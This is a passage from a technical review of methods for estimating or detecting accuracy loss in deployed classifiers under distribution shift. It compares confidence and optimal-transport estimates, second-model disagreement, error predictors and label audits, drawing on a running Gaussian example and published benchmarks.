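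To test the assumption more directly, Lu and colleagues randomly changed the class proportions in seven of the image collections. In CIFAR-10, where each class starts at 10% of the images, a typical class grew or shrank by about four percentage points. COTT's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 1.7 to 4.0 points, higher than ATC's 3.1. COT's error rose only from 2.2 to 2.8, the lowest of any method on those images. On the collections with new subgroups, COTT remained ahead. The transport methods can thus tolerate modest changes in class proportions, but the guaranteed minimum for COT's estimate falls by the full amount of the change.

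The transport methods also need more data than a simple threshold does. In an earlier version of the work, *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied the number of test images from 100 to 10,000. COT needed about 1,000 images to beat ATC and worked best with at least ten per class on average. It deteriorated with one or two per class, whereas ATC was insensitive to the number of images. This is because COT compares whole distributions, and a small sample may not have the reference proportions even when nothing has changed. COT's computing time grows with the cube of the number of items, so the researchers split very large samples into batches.

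### Radar echoes from the sea

The 2026 study by Zang and colleagues tested the approach on 71 radar recordings made off Yantai, China. The recordings were about 65 seconds each, taken over three days in seas of varying roughness. The targets were two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated target that the researchers added to the recordings. Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70 recordings. This gave 560 estimates to compare with the true error rates.

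The study's methods are called probabilistic optimal transport (POT) and thresholded probabilistic optimal transport (TPOT). Their formulas are the same as those for COT and COTT, including the costs, the use of reference proportions and the way of choosing the threshold. The lower limits on the true error and on the transport estimate are also the same. The study adds a test on measured radar data, where the differences between the methods are far larger than in the 2023 benchmark.

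| Number of classes | Average confidence | ATC (entropy) | POT | TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.2 | 27.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 35.8 | 28.8 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 29.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 31.4 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

These are balanced errors in percentage points, which cannot be compared directly with the averages from 2023. Zang and colleagues grouped the recordings into intervals by the detector's true error rate, averaged the estimation errors within each interval, and weighted the intervals equally. They did this because recordings on which the detector works well could dominate an ordinary average. The balanced figure gives a few recordings with very high error rates as much influence as many with low ones, and average confidence does worst on the high-error recordings. This is sensible for a monitor meant to catch failures, but it makes average confidence look worse than it would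 on a typical recording.

With two classes, average confidence often greatly underestimated high error rates, and the gap widened as the pseudo-label shift grew. POT's errors showed no such trend and mostly stayed below 10 points. The theory predicts this when clutter changes but the share of echoes from targets does not. Zang and colleagues assume that the types of target stay the same and their proportions do not vary substantially. This is a demanding assumption for a working radar, since the number of ships in view changes with the traffic.

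They also acknowledge that the transport methods cannot detect errors that leave the class proportions unchanged, such as a systematic swap of classes. The last row of the running example's table shows the extreme case, in which the two classes swap meaning and none of the four estimates changes. Zang and colleagues plan controlled tests that keep the class proportions fixed while the error rate rises substantially.

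## The view that a second model should check the first

The confidence scores in the previous section come from the same model as the labels, so a classifier that has learned something false can be wrong with high confidence. If a second model labels the same input differently, at least one of the two must be wrong, even if the true label is unknown. Proponents of using a second model therefore treat disagreement as a sign of error.

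The weak point is the errors that both models make, because two models that give the same wrong label agree. With two classes, let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of the models and b the share of items that both get wrong. The models disagree exactly when only one of them is wrong, so:

disagreement = (e₁ − b) + (e₂ − b) = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

When two models are equally accurate, their disagreement rate equals their error rate only if the second model repeats exactly half of the first one's errors. For example, if each model errs on 30% of items and both err on the same 15%, they disagree on 30%. If both err on the same 25%, they disagree on only 10%. If their errors are statistically independent, both err on 9% of items and they disagree on 42%, which overestimates the error rate. On its own, a disagreement rate of 10% proves only that the two models' average error rate is at least 5%.

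### Copies trained separately

The simplest second model is the same classifier trained again. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) observed that two networks of the same design, trained on separate data sets of the same size, disagreed on about as many new items as each got wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that this nearly holds even when both networks learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of the training images.

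They tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. With separate training data, the error rate was typically 0.9 to 1.0 times the disagreement. With shared training data, it was 1.0 to 1.3 times the disagreement, so the estimate was somewhat too low. The relation also held for poor networks, including some trained on only 2,000 images that were wrong more than half the time.

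Jiang and colleagues attribute the match between disagreement and error to the calibration of a whole collection of training runs, not of a single network. Suppose a share s of all runs would assign each input in a group to class 1. Two runs chosen at random disagree on such an input with probability 2s(1 − s). If the collection is calibrated, a share s of these inputs belongs to class 1, so a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability s(1 − s) + (1 − s)s, which also equals 2s(1 − s).

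Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training item, meet this condition in the running example if their training sets are very large. Before deployment, two of them trained on separate data disagree on 22.5% of items, and each misclassifies 22.5%. After class 1 moves to N(0,1), they disagree on 26.4% but each misclassifies 36.2%. The old training labels no longer match the new data, so the collection is no longer calibrated.

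The classifier with a threshold of 0 does not meet the condition even before deployment. If a second copy has learned a threshold of 0.2, the two disagree on only 4.8% of items, although each errs on about 16%. After the shift, they disagree on 6.1% and each errs on about a third. They make nearly the same mistakes because they have learned nearly the same rule. The networks of Jiang and colleagues were closer to the nearest-neighbour case because they fitted their training data almost perfectly, including its accidental patterns.

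Jiang and colleagues also tested real shifts using PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error rate except when the shift was from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, or sketches to photographs. An operator with only unlabelled sketches could not have known that their shift was one of these exceptions.

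Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, make a general version of this objection. They show that the calibration of such a collection can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when monitoring most depends on it, and that checking the calibration on new data requires labels. The resulting errors vary widely in size. In the 2023 benchmark by Lu and colleagues, the error rate estimated from disagreement on Amazon reviews differed from the true rate by 17 points.

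### A student that imitates the classifier

*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model, the "student", to predict the classifier's decisions. The student is trained on the classifier's training data, with the classifier's own predictions replacing the true labels. In operation, both models label every item, and the Page–Hinkley test, a standard test for a rising error rate, monitors how often the two disagree. Because the student learned to imitate the classifier on familiar inputs, it is expected to do so less well on unfamiliar ones.

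All the student's information about the classes comes from the classifier's predictions, so it is independent of the classifier only in the details of its training. Its errors in imitating the classifier depend only on the inputs, so STUDD, like DriftLens, cannot detect a change that does not affect the inputs.

A good student also produces a weak signal. If the student in the running example learns a threshold of 0.05, it differs from the classifier on 1.2% of items before the shift and 1.6% after. Detecting that increase would take about 7,500 items in each data set, compared with about 64 for a test on the share of items assigned to class 1.

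Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD on 19 data streams, such as electricity prices, insect recordings and credit applications, using random forests for both models. Each alarm triggered retraining on the latest 500 or 1,000 items, which somebody would have to label. They ranked ten methods by the classifier's resulting quality and by the number of labels used, with 1 as the best.

| Method | Average rank for quality | Average rank for few labels |
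|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 7.82 | 2.13 |
| STUDD | 6.97 | 3.50 |
| Test on the classifier's outputs, fixed reference | 5.79 | 4.76 |
| Test on each input feature | 4.50 | 8.58 |
| Test on true errors, all labels available | 4.34 | 6.24 |
| Retrain at regular intervals | 4.16 | 9.24 |

Cerqueira and colleagues describe STUDD as conservative. It saves labels, but partly because it misses changes. On a stream of bicycle rentals, STUDD raised no alarm, and the classifier ended with a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The classifier reached 0.31 with monitoring of its true errors and 0.33 with a test on each input feature.

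### Rivals trained to disagree

Two models trained in the ordinary way may share a mistake because nothing in their training encourages them to disagree. Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in 2023, trains a second model to disagree with the classifier on as many operational items as possible while doing about as well as the classifier on the reference data. If the second model can disagree with the classifier much more on operational data than on fresh reference data, the reference data do not settle which of the two is right, and Detectron raises an alarm.

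Rosenfeld and Garg used the same idea in 2023 to put an upper limit on the classifier's error rate. They look for the rival whose disagreement with the classifier increases most from reference to operational data, and call this increase the disagreement discrepancy. The classifier's error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with the true labelling rule. If that rule has stayed the same and is among the possible rivals, the error rate cannot have risen by more than the discrepancy.

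In the running example, suppose the possible rivals are all the single thresholds whose accuracy on the reference data is at most one percentage point below the classifier's. These are the thresholds between −0.29 and 0.29. The table shows the largest disagreement any of them can reach.

| Change after deployment | True accuracy | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 7.0% |
| Class 1 moves to N(0,1) | 67.1% | 9.7% |
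| Class 1 moves onto class 0 | 50.0% | 8.0% |
| Class 1 moves away, to N(3,1) | 92.0% | 4.1% |
| Inputs gather between −0.5 and 0.5 | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| Class 1 grows to 90% | 84.1% | 7.8% |
| Classes swap meaning | 15.9% | 7.0% |

Disagreement falls when class 1 moves away from class 0 and the classifier improves, which is an advantage over SafeML's distances. It also rises sharply in the covariate shift, the type of change these methods were designed to detect. Disagreement works poorly for concept shifts. When class 1 lands on top of class 0, accuracy falls to 50%, but disagreement is hardly higher than when class 1 grows harmlessly.

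The result depends heavily on which second models the monitor allows. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a perfect classifier whose inputs move to a region the training data did not cover. The classifier still classifies every input correctly. But a flexible second model can change its decision boundary in the new region without losing accuracy on the old data, so it often disagrees with the classifier and causes a false alarm. A less flexible model could not change its boundary this way, but it might be unable to represent the correct rule.

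### D3M

Detectron needs the training data after deployment and must train new rival models for every batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), a three-stage method designed to avoid both requirements.

1. **Train.** The network's last layer learns a probability distribution over possible class scores instead of a single set of scores. The average prediction serves as the classifier, and random draws from the distribution serve as rivals.
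2. **Calibrate.** D3M repeatedly draws small samples of held-out reference items, 1,000 in all, and labels them with the classifier. For each sample it draws 5,000 rivals and records the highest disagreement rate among them. This shows how much disagreement is normal.
3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the same maximum for an equally large sample of operational items. It raises an alarm if the result is above the level that only a chosen share of the calibration samples exceeded, for example 10%.

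D3M thus compares the rivals' labels with the classifier's predicted labels, without assuming that the predicted labels are true. Any independence has to come from the rivals, which share every layer of the network except the last. Nguyen and colleagues found that rivals drawn this way mostly agree with the classifier. To get more variety, D3M draws each rival's label at random according to the rival's probabilities, so a label with 90% probability is not drawn one time in ten. If the rivals are nearly identical apart from this randomness, their rate of disagreement is close to one minus the classifier's average confidence. D3M would then miss the same confident mistakes that average confidence misses, such as those made when class 1 moves onto class 0.

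#### The guarantees

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of D3M that can search all sufficiently accurate rival models. They assume two classes and a labelling rule that stays the same after deployment, which rules out concept shift.

They prove that the false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level if no accurate rival disagrees with the classifier more on operational data than on reference data. This condition is stricter than requiring the shift to be harmless. In Amoukou and colleagues' example, the shift is harmless but an accurate rival does disagree more on operational data, so the guarantee does not apply.

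Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that increased disagreement implies increased error, but its condition cannot hold for a real shift. It requires disagreement to increase by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. The inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can increase by at most the distance itself. The proof in the other direction is sound, because when the error rate rises under a fixed labelling rule, at least one accurate second model, the true rule itself, disagrees with the classifier more often.

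Given enough items, the idealised D3M detects a harmful shift with high probability if the largest disagreement between the classifier and any rival is higher on operational data than on reference data. It needs fewer items when the shift is stronger and the classifier is more accurate. But some rivals may already disagree with the classifier so much on the reference data that the largest disagreement does not rise on operational data. The true-alarm rate is then about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many items arrive. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a more accurate classifier, which leaves less room for accurate rivals to differ from it.

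#### The experiments

Nguyen and colleagues used three public data sets on which classifiers are known to lose accuracy. In the first, a model trained on heart disease patients from Cleveland and Hungary then diagnosed patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. In the second, a network trained on CIFAR-10 classified CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,000 images collected in nearly the same way. The third was Camelyon17, in which a network that detects cancer in lymph node tissue classified slides from a different hospital. The table shows the share of operational samples that caused an alarm. The count-based test uses the method of Lipton and colleagues as a shift detector.

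| Data | Items per sample | D3M | Detectron | Entropy of an ensemble | Count-based test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% | 13% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% | 82% | 64% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 40% | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74% | 83% | 68% | 12% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 89% | 97% | 14% | 16% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 99% | 96% | 82% | 87% |

With 200 items, D3M raised an alarm at least 99% of the time on all three datasets. With 50 items, it was usually a little behind Detectron, a reasonable trade-off for not needing the training data. Its results also varied widely between training runs. On the heart data with 50 items, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points.

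These rates are probably higher than an operator would see, because Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings partly by how well D3M detected the shifts, and an operator cannot do this before a shift has happened. They also kept training new versions until ten had false-alarm rates below 10% on unshifted data, and averaged the results of only those ten. An operator could also discard versions with too many false alarms, since that check needs only reference data.

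The three public data sets contain only harmful shifts. To test D3M on harmless shifts as well, Nguyen and colleagues used the records of more than 200,000 hospital patients to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on earlier patients lost little accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms at a nominal rate of 5%. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 became much less accurate as the share of patients over 85 grew, which D3M and the other methods all detected.

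### A model that predicts errors

Amoukou and colleagues have the second model predict how wrong the classifier will be on each item, rather than label the item again. They argue that this can be easier than the original task, because the second model may only need to recognise a few groups of inputs on which the classifier does badly. The second model is independent of the classifier because it learns from true labels, on reference data that the classifier was not trained on.

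The predictions only need to separate large errors from small ones, even if they are otherwise inaccurate. Amoukou and colleagues use further labelled data to choose a threshold so that at most 20% of the items above it have small errors (false discoveries). After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of items above the threshold and raises an alarm when that share has clearly increased. It uses a version of the sequential test that Podkopaev and Ramdas developed for true labels.

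The limit on false alarms requires that false discoveries make up no larger a share of all items than they did in the reference data. Amoukou and colleagues checked this condition with true labels and found that it held only about half the time, though the excess was often below one percentage point.

In tests on four data sets, including house prices and credit applications, most of one group was removed from the classifier's training data, and the group was then gradually brought back. The monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When it averaged the predicted errors instead of using the threshold, it detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error predictor was poor, accounting for at most 26% of the variation in the errors.

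A harder test used US census data. The researchers trained a classifier on each state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. The monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false.

Amoukou and colleagues also compared their monitor with Detectron on health survey data, where the first 1,300 operational items contained no shift. On batches of 100 of these items, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 cases, and their monitor raised none. With 8,593 items, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts and their monitor detected 74%, but 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4% of their monitor's. A properly calibrated test should rarely raise an alarm on unshifted data, so Detectron's figures may partly reflect how Amoukou and colleagues set it up.

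An error predictor captures only the weaknesses that the classifier already had on the reference data. In the running example, the best possible predictor gives each input its probability of error before the shift, which is one minus the calibrated confidence. Its estimates are therefore exactly as far off as those from average confidence. The predictor is more useful when the classifier's confidence is badly calibrated, or when a group that the classifier handles badly becomes more common.

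### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from different developers may not solve the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions, with 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

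On the larger leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched 13% of the time. On the smaller one, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

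Some of this agreement may not reflect shared mistakes. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same one more often than by chance. If the answer key is wrong, two good models can agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong, which would make accurate models look more alike. Neither explanation helps a monitor much on questions with tempting wrong answers, because the value of a second check there depends on how often both models give the same wrong label, whatever the cause.

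Suppose a model errs on 30% of four-choice questions and a second model, acting as the judge, errs on 20%. The monitor counts every answer that matches the judge's as correct. If the errors are independent and the wrong answers random, the two match on 58% of questions, and the accuracy estimate is 12 points below the true 70%. If they instead err together on 15% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they match on 74%, and the estimate is 4 points too high.

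Kim and colleagues observed this when they had language models judge other models' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company or family. It underestimated models stronger than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong where its own answers were wrong. They cite concurrent work by Goel and colleagues, who used a different measure of similarity. That work likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that judges favour models like themselves. Kim and colleagues recommend using true labels to measure the judge's error separately for each model it evaluates.

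### Different data, different inputs

Defenders of a second model can reply that these models were all trained in much the same way on much the same material, and that a monitor's designer can choose a more independent one. Separate training data removed most of the underestimate in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues. A different architecture also helps, but on the larger leaderboard most of the agreement on wrong answers remained. Two models with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers only 7.6 percentage points more often than comparable pairs with different architectures.

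A second model can do more if it uses a different sensor, because a model with the same inputs as the first cannot recover information that those inputs lack. Suppose a second sensor in the running example also gives N(−1,1) for class 0 and N(+1,1) for class 1, with noise independent of the first sensor's. A second classifier uses only this sensor, with a threshold of 0. Before the shift, the two classifiers disagree on 26.7% of items. If class 1 moves to N(0,1) on the first sensor only, they disagree on 38.4%, and a test would need about 125 items in each data set to detect the increase. If class 1 instead moves onto class 0 on the first sensor, disagreement rises to 50.0%, although the first classifier's average confidence does not change.

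This works only if the second sensor does not fail in the same way as the first. Fog could affect two cameras alike, and then both classifiers might miss the same objects. Disagreement also does not show which classifier is at fault. If class 1 moves to N(0,1) on the second sensor instead, disagreement is again 38.4%, but the deployed classifier is as accurate as before. If the two classes swap meaning, both classifiers become wrong and disagreement stays at 26.7%.

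Another way to address the objection about shared errors is to train the second model to disagree with the first. This does not require a second sensor or a second developer. But the second model must still fit the old labels, so it cannot reveal that those labels are no longer correct.

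## The view that some true labels are indispensable

Every method described so far relies on something from the reference data still holding, such as the old error rates, class proportions or calibration, or the old labels that a second model has to fit. If it no longer holds, unlabelled data may not show this. Supporters of true labels conclude that people must label some of the operational data, though the number of labels needed is often small.

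### Why unlabelled data leave accuracy open

Garg and colleagues, whose thresholded confidence method needs no new labels, also proved that no method without new labels can work for every kind of shift. Even with unlimited data, an operator using such a method knows only the joint distribution of inputs and labels before deployment and the distribution of inputs afterwards. These two distributions determine the accuracy of every possible classifier only if, together with assumptions about the shift, they leave exactly one possible relation P(Y|X) between label and input after deployment.

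If only one relation between inputs and class probabilities is possible, the operator can calculate the probability that a decision is wrong at each input and average it over the new inputs. If two relations both fit everything the operator knows, they must differ somewhere in the probability they give class 1. A classifier that assigns class 0 wherever class 1 is more probable under the first relation than under the second, and class 1 wherever it is less probable, has a higher error rate under the first relation. The operator's data are the same in both cases, so no calculation from those data can give both error rates.

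Without any assumptions, the inputs are compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%, because the true labels could match all of the classifier's decisions or none of them.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two normally distributed classes, as in the running example. Suppose the inputs used to be an equal mixture of N(−1,1) and N(+1,1), and the second component now makes up 90%. This could be a label shift, in which class 1 has grown to 90% of items. It could equally be a covariate shift, in which inputs around +1 have become more common but the probability of class 1 at each input is unchanged, so class 1 makes up only 72.0% of items. A classifier that predicts class 1 for inputs above 0.5 has an accuracy of 71.6% under the label shift and 80.5% under the covariate shift. Because the new inputs have the same distribution in both cases, a method that uses only unlabeled inputs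 cannot estimate both accuracies correctly.

Garg and colleagues write that the two error rates differ for every classifier, but this claim relies on a sign error in the last line of their proof. When the threshold is 0, accuracy is 84.1% under both explanations because the example is symmetric. Their conclusion still holds, because it requires only one classifier for which the error rates differ.

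### Changes that leave the inputs alone

Detecting a shift is easier than estimating accuracy, but some shifts cannot be detected without labels. Hinder and colleagues showed in 2020 that detecting a shift in unlabelled data amounts to testing whether the data depend on when they arrived. According to *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which summarises this work, some detectors can find any such dependence under broad conditions. But if the inputs keep the same distribution and only their relation to the labels changes, the unlabelled data do not depend on when they arrived, so these detectors cannot find the shift.

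*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* proves that this limit also applies to monitors that estimate from the inputs how wrong each of a share-ranking model's predictions will be, then combine those estimates. The error predictor of Amoukou and colleagues has the same limit.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) studies the monitoring of credit decisions using 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club. Solozobov trained a simple model on loans from 2008 to predict defaults, then applied it to loans made over the next ten years. Four label-free measures tracked the input features, the model's scores, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence.

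Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcome of some loans, from 3% of them in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards, without changing the inputs. Reversing a random quarter of the outcomes would lower a model's accuracy from 80% to 65%, but all four measures stayed exactly the same in every year. In another test, Solozobov added noise to three of the inputs, once with the original outcomes and once with some of them reversed, and the measures did not distinguish between the two versions.

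None of the measures uses the outcomes, so these results were certain in advance. Solozobov therefore presents them as a check that no label information had leaked into the monitors. They confirm the limit but don't show how often real changes leave the inputs unchanged.

Benchmarks of label-free detectors can show which ones best detect changes in the inputs, but they cannot remove this limit either. In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) tested seven detectors on eleven real data streams, after excluding three other detectors that were too slow or depended on chance. They recommend three of the seven, depending on which measure of success matters to the user.

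A monitor that uses true labels only to count errors can also miss drift. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019), also by Hinder and colleagues, describes two clusters of points, each containing both classes in different proportions, and a classifier that separates the clusters with a straight boundary. All the points of one class then move parallel to the boundary without crossing it. The classifier makes the same number of errors as before, so a detector that tracks its error rate raises no alarm. But the classes are now much easier to separate, and a retrained classifier could be almost perfect. A detector that compares the data directly does detect the change.

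For this reason, the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) considers detectors based on a model's loss unsuitable in general for monitoring whether a distribution has changed. The objection is fair if the aim is to find every change, but it matters less to an operator who wants to know whether a deployed classifier has become worse, because the classifier in this example has not.

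### When a monitor's score stays the same

A monitor can also miss a large change in the inputs if it reduces each item to a single score. Two papers by Johan Hallberg Szabadváry study this for monitors called conformal test martingales, which score how typical each item is and rank each new score among the earlier ones. If the data have not changed, the ranks are evenly spread. The monitor bets against this even spread, and large winnings are evidence of a change. A shift that leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged also leaves the ranks evenly spread, so the monitor wins nothing.

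The first paper, *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), describes a monitor that has the true labels and still misses the shift. The simulated data were pairs of numbers, an input x and a label y, with a correlation of ½. The score was the probability density of y given x, the ideal score for prediction. After 10,000 pairs, the averages of x and y moved from (0, 0) to (20, 10), so the new data formed a separate cluster. The monitor's winnings did not grow, although a far smaller move, to (2, 2), drove them above 10^255.

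The larger shift went undetected because it did not change which values of y are likely at each x, so predictions of y stayed valid and just as precise. The example is a covariate shift that is harmless to predictions, so it does not show that labels fail to reveal harmful shifts. Solozobov cites the example for the opposite case, in which the inputs stay the same while their relation to the labels changes.

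*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) tests a monitor that uses no labels on a shift that would be harmful. The monitor's score was the confidence of a classifier trained on handwritten digits, which classified about 92.6% of the digits correctly. A program replaced each digit in a test stream with one of the five handwritten letters on which the classifier's confidence was closest to its confidence on that digit. The monitor's winnings looked the same for these letters as for real digits, although the classifier could only answer with a digit and so got every letter wrong.

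This experiment required carefully selecting letters by confidence. When the stream contained letters chosen without regard to confidence, the monitor's winnings grew exponentially. An attacker who knows the score could select letters by confidence, but it's less clear how often such a selection would happen by accident.

In the running example, when class 1 moves onto class 0, the whole distribution of the classifier's confidence stays the same, not only its average, so no monitor based only on confidence can detect the change. A count of predicted labels would detect it. This kind of blind spot is specific to one score, so a monitor that uses a different score may not have it.

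### Do natural shifts disturb the inputs?

Defenders of label-free monitoring can accept all of this and reply that natural changes seldom leave the inputs untouched. The Lending Club data support this reply. Lenders often measure change with the population stability index, which compares how items are spread over ranges of values, and a common rule is that a value above 0.2 indicates a significant shift. Before Solozobov altered the data, the index for the input features was above 0.5 in every year from 2009, while the default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017.

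The experiments of Garg and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their accuracy estimates were wrong by an average of 2.9 percentage points on a newer version of CIFAR-10 and by 4.5 points on microscope images of cells from new laboratory batches. On digits from other collections, the error was 3.5 points, compared with 14.8 when average confidence was used as the estimate. The estimates could not have been this close if most of the lost accuracy came from changes that the inputs do not reflect.

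Souza and colleagues add that some changes that seem undetectable can be tracked as they happen. For example, two clusters of points, one for each class, might slowly circle each other until they have traded places. The inputs at the end look just like those at the start, so comparing the two shows no change. But a monitor that checks often enough can follow each cluster and keep its original label. This requires the clusters to move only a little between checks and to stay apart. In the running example, which has only one input, the classes would have to pass through each other to trade places, and the monitor would lose track of them.

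This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the image collections could hardly contain a change in what the classes mean, because the people who assembled them kept the classes fixed, so a sketch of a dog still counts as a dog. But in a telecoms company, engineers may decide that a familiar log pattern is a fault, and fraudsters have a reason to keep the inputs unchanged. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a companion study on card fraud, Solozobov notes that fraudsters adapt their methods while preserving the statistical profile of legitimate transactions.

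Second, the reply is about whether a monitor raises an alarm, and an alarm does not show how accurate the model is. On the Lending Club data, all four measures were above their alarm thresholds from 2012 onwards, whether or not Solozobov had added noise. An operator would have received the same warning every year and could not have told from it whether the model had become slightly worse or useless. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) consider a company that has checked many past shifts with labels and uses the results to judge new ones. That could help with familiar kinds of shift, but it assumes that new shifts resemble old ones.

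### What a random audit shows

In a label audit, the operator draws some operational items at random, has people label them, and counts how many of the classifier's decisions were right. This requires no assumption about the type of shift. After class 1 moves to N(0,1), an audit of 200 items gives an estimated accuracy of about 67%, plus or minus 6.5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimate of 81.0%, and more unlabelled data would make that estimate more precise without correcting its error.

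Detecting a drop in accuracy takes fewer labels than measuring accuracy. If the operator knows that accuracy was 84.1% before deployment, the expected result of an audit reaches the 5% critical value at about 18 labels, and an audit with about 60 labels detects the drop nine times out of ten.

The swap of classes is the easiest change to detect with true labels, though none of the label-free measures can detect it. After the swap, the classifier would get three or fewer of ten random items right 94% of the time. Without the swap, this would happen in about one in 5,000 audits.

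The labels must be right. If reviewers mislabel a random 5% of items, the measured accuracy after the shift is 65.4% instead of 67.1%, a small error compared with the margin. It would be worse if reviewers saw the classifier's decision first and tended to agree with it, because their labels would then depend on the classifier and the audit would overestimate its accuracy.

### Adding a proxy

Prediction-powered inference combines a few true labels with a cheap estimate, or proxy, that is available for every item. For an audit of accuracy, the truth is 1 if the classifier's decision on an item was right and 0 if it was wrong. The proxy might be the classifier's confidence. The estimate is then:

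accuracy ≈ (average proxy over all items) + (average of truth minus proxy over the labelled items)

The first part uses all the unlabelled data but may be biased, and the second part measures that bias. In the running example, average confidence over all items is 81%. Suppose the 200 audited items are slightly easier than usual, with an average confidence of 83%, and 69% of the decisions on them are right. Average confidence is then 14 points too high on these items, so the estimate is 81 − 14, or 67%, compared with 69% from the audit alone.

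A poor proxy makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided the audited items are a random sample and nobody used their labels to build the proxy. The table gives the margins for 200 labels and a practically unlimited number of unlabelled items.

| Change after deployment | True accuracy | Average confidence alone | Margin, labels alone | Margin, labels and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
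| None | 84.1% | 84.1% | ±5.1 | ±4.6 |
| Class 1 moves to N(0,1) | 67.1% | 81.0% | ±6.5 | ±6.4 |
| Class 1 moves onto class 0 | 50.0% | 84.1% | ±6.9 | ±7.2 |
| Classes swap meaning | 15.9% | 84.1% | ±5.1 | ±6.1 |

After class 1 moves to N(0,1), using confidence improves the estimate only as much as about nine extra labels would. Confidence helps only to the extent that it separates right decisions from wrong ones, and after this shift it hardly does. Decisions on inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 are right 54.6% of the time, and the more confident decisions are right only 72.7% of the time. In the last two rows, confidence is either unrelated to whether a decision is right or higher when the decision is wrong, and the margin grows.

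A better proxy reduces the margin more. One option uses the separate classifier on the second sensor from the previous section. This proxy is 1 when the two classifiers agree and 0 when they disagree. After class 1 moves to N(0,1) on the first sensor only, it reduces the margin from 6.5 points to 5.5, equivalent to having about 284 labels instead of 200. Multiplying the proxy by a weight, based on how closely it follows the truth in the labelled sample, reduces the margin further, to about 4.9 points. The same weighting prevents the losses in the last two rows of the table.

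Self-labelling, which treats every predicted label as true, sets the proxy to 1 for every item. The first part of the formula is then 100% and the second part subtracts the audited error rate, so the result is the same as the audit's without any proxy. Zhang, Cai and colleagues use prediction-powered inference in their monitor for harmful shifts.

### Which items to label

When true labels are expensive, monitoring teams may collect them only for the items the classifier is least sure about. This makes the monitoring circular again, because the classifier's own confidence determines which of its decisions anyone checks. Confident mistakes, which a confidence-based monitor already misses, then go unchecked.

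After class 1 moves to N(0,1), 31.2% of items have inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. If people label all of these items and the operator relies on confidence for the rest, the accuracy estimate falls only from 81.0% to 78.7%, while the true accuracy is 67.1%. When class 1 moves onto class 0, the same procedure lowers the estimate from 84.1% to 81.2%, while the true accuracy is 50.0%. Treating the labeled items as typical of all items would instead underestimate accuracy, giving 54.6% after the first shift.

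The operator can still label uncertain items more often than others, as long as every item has a known chance above zero of entering the audit. The operator then weights each audited item by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a 1% chance counts as 100 items and one with a 5% chance counts as 20. In the running example, the operator could divide 200 labels equally between the uncertain items and the rest, then weight the two results by 31.2% and 68.8%. This gives the correct 67.1% on average.

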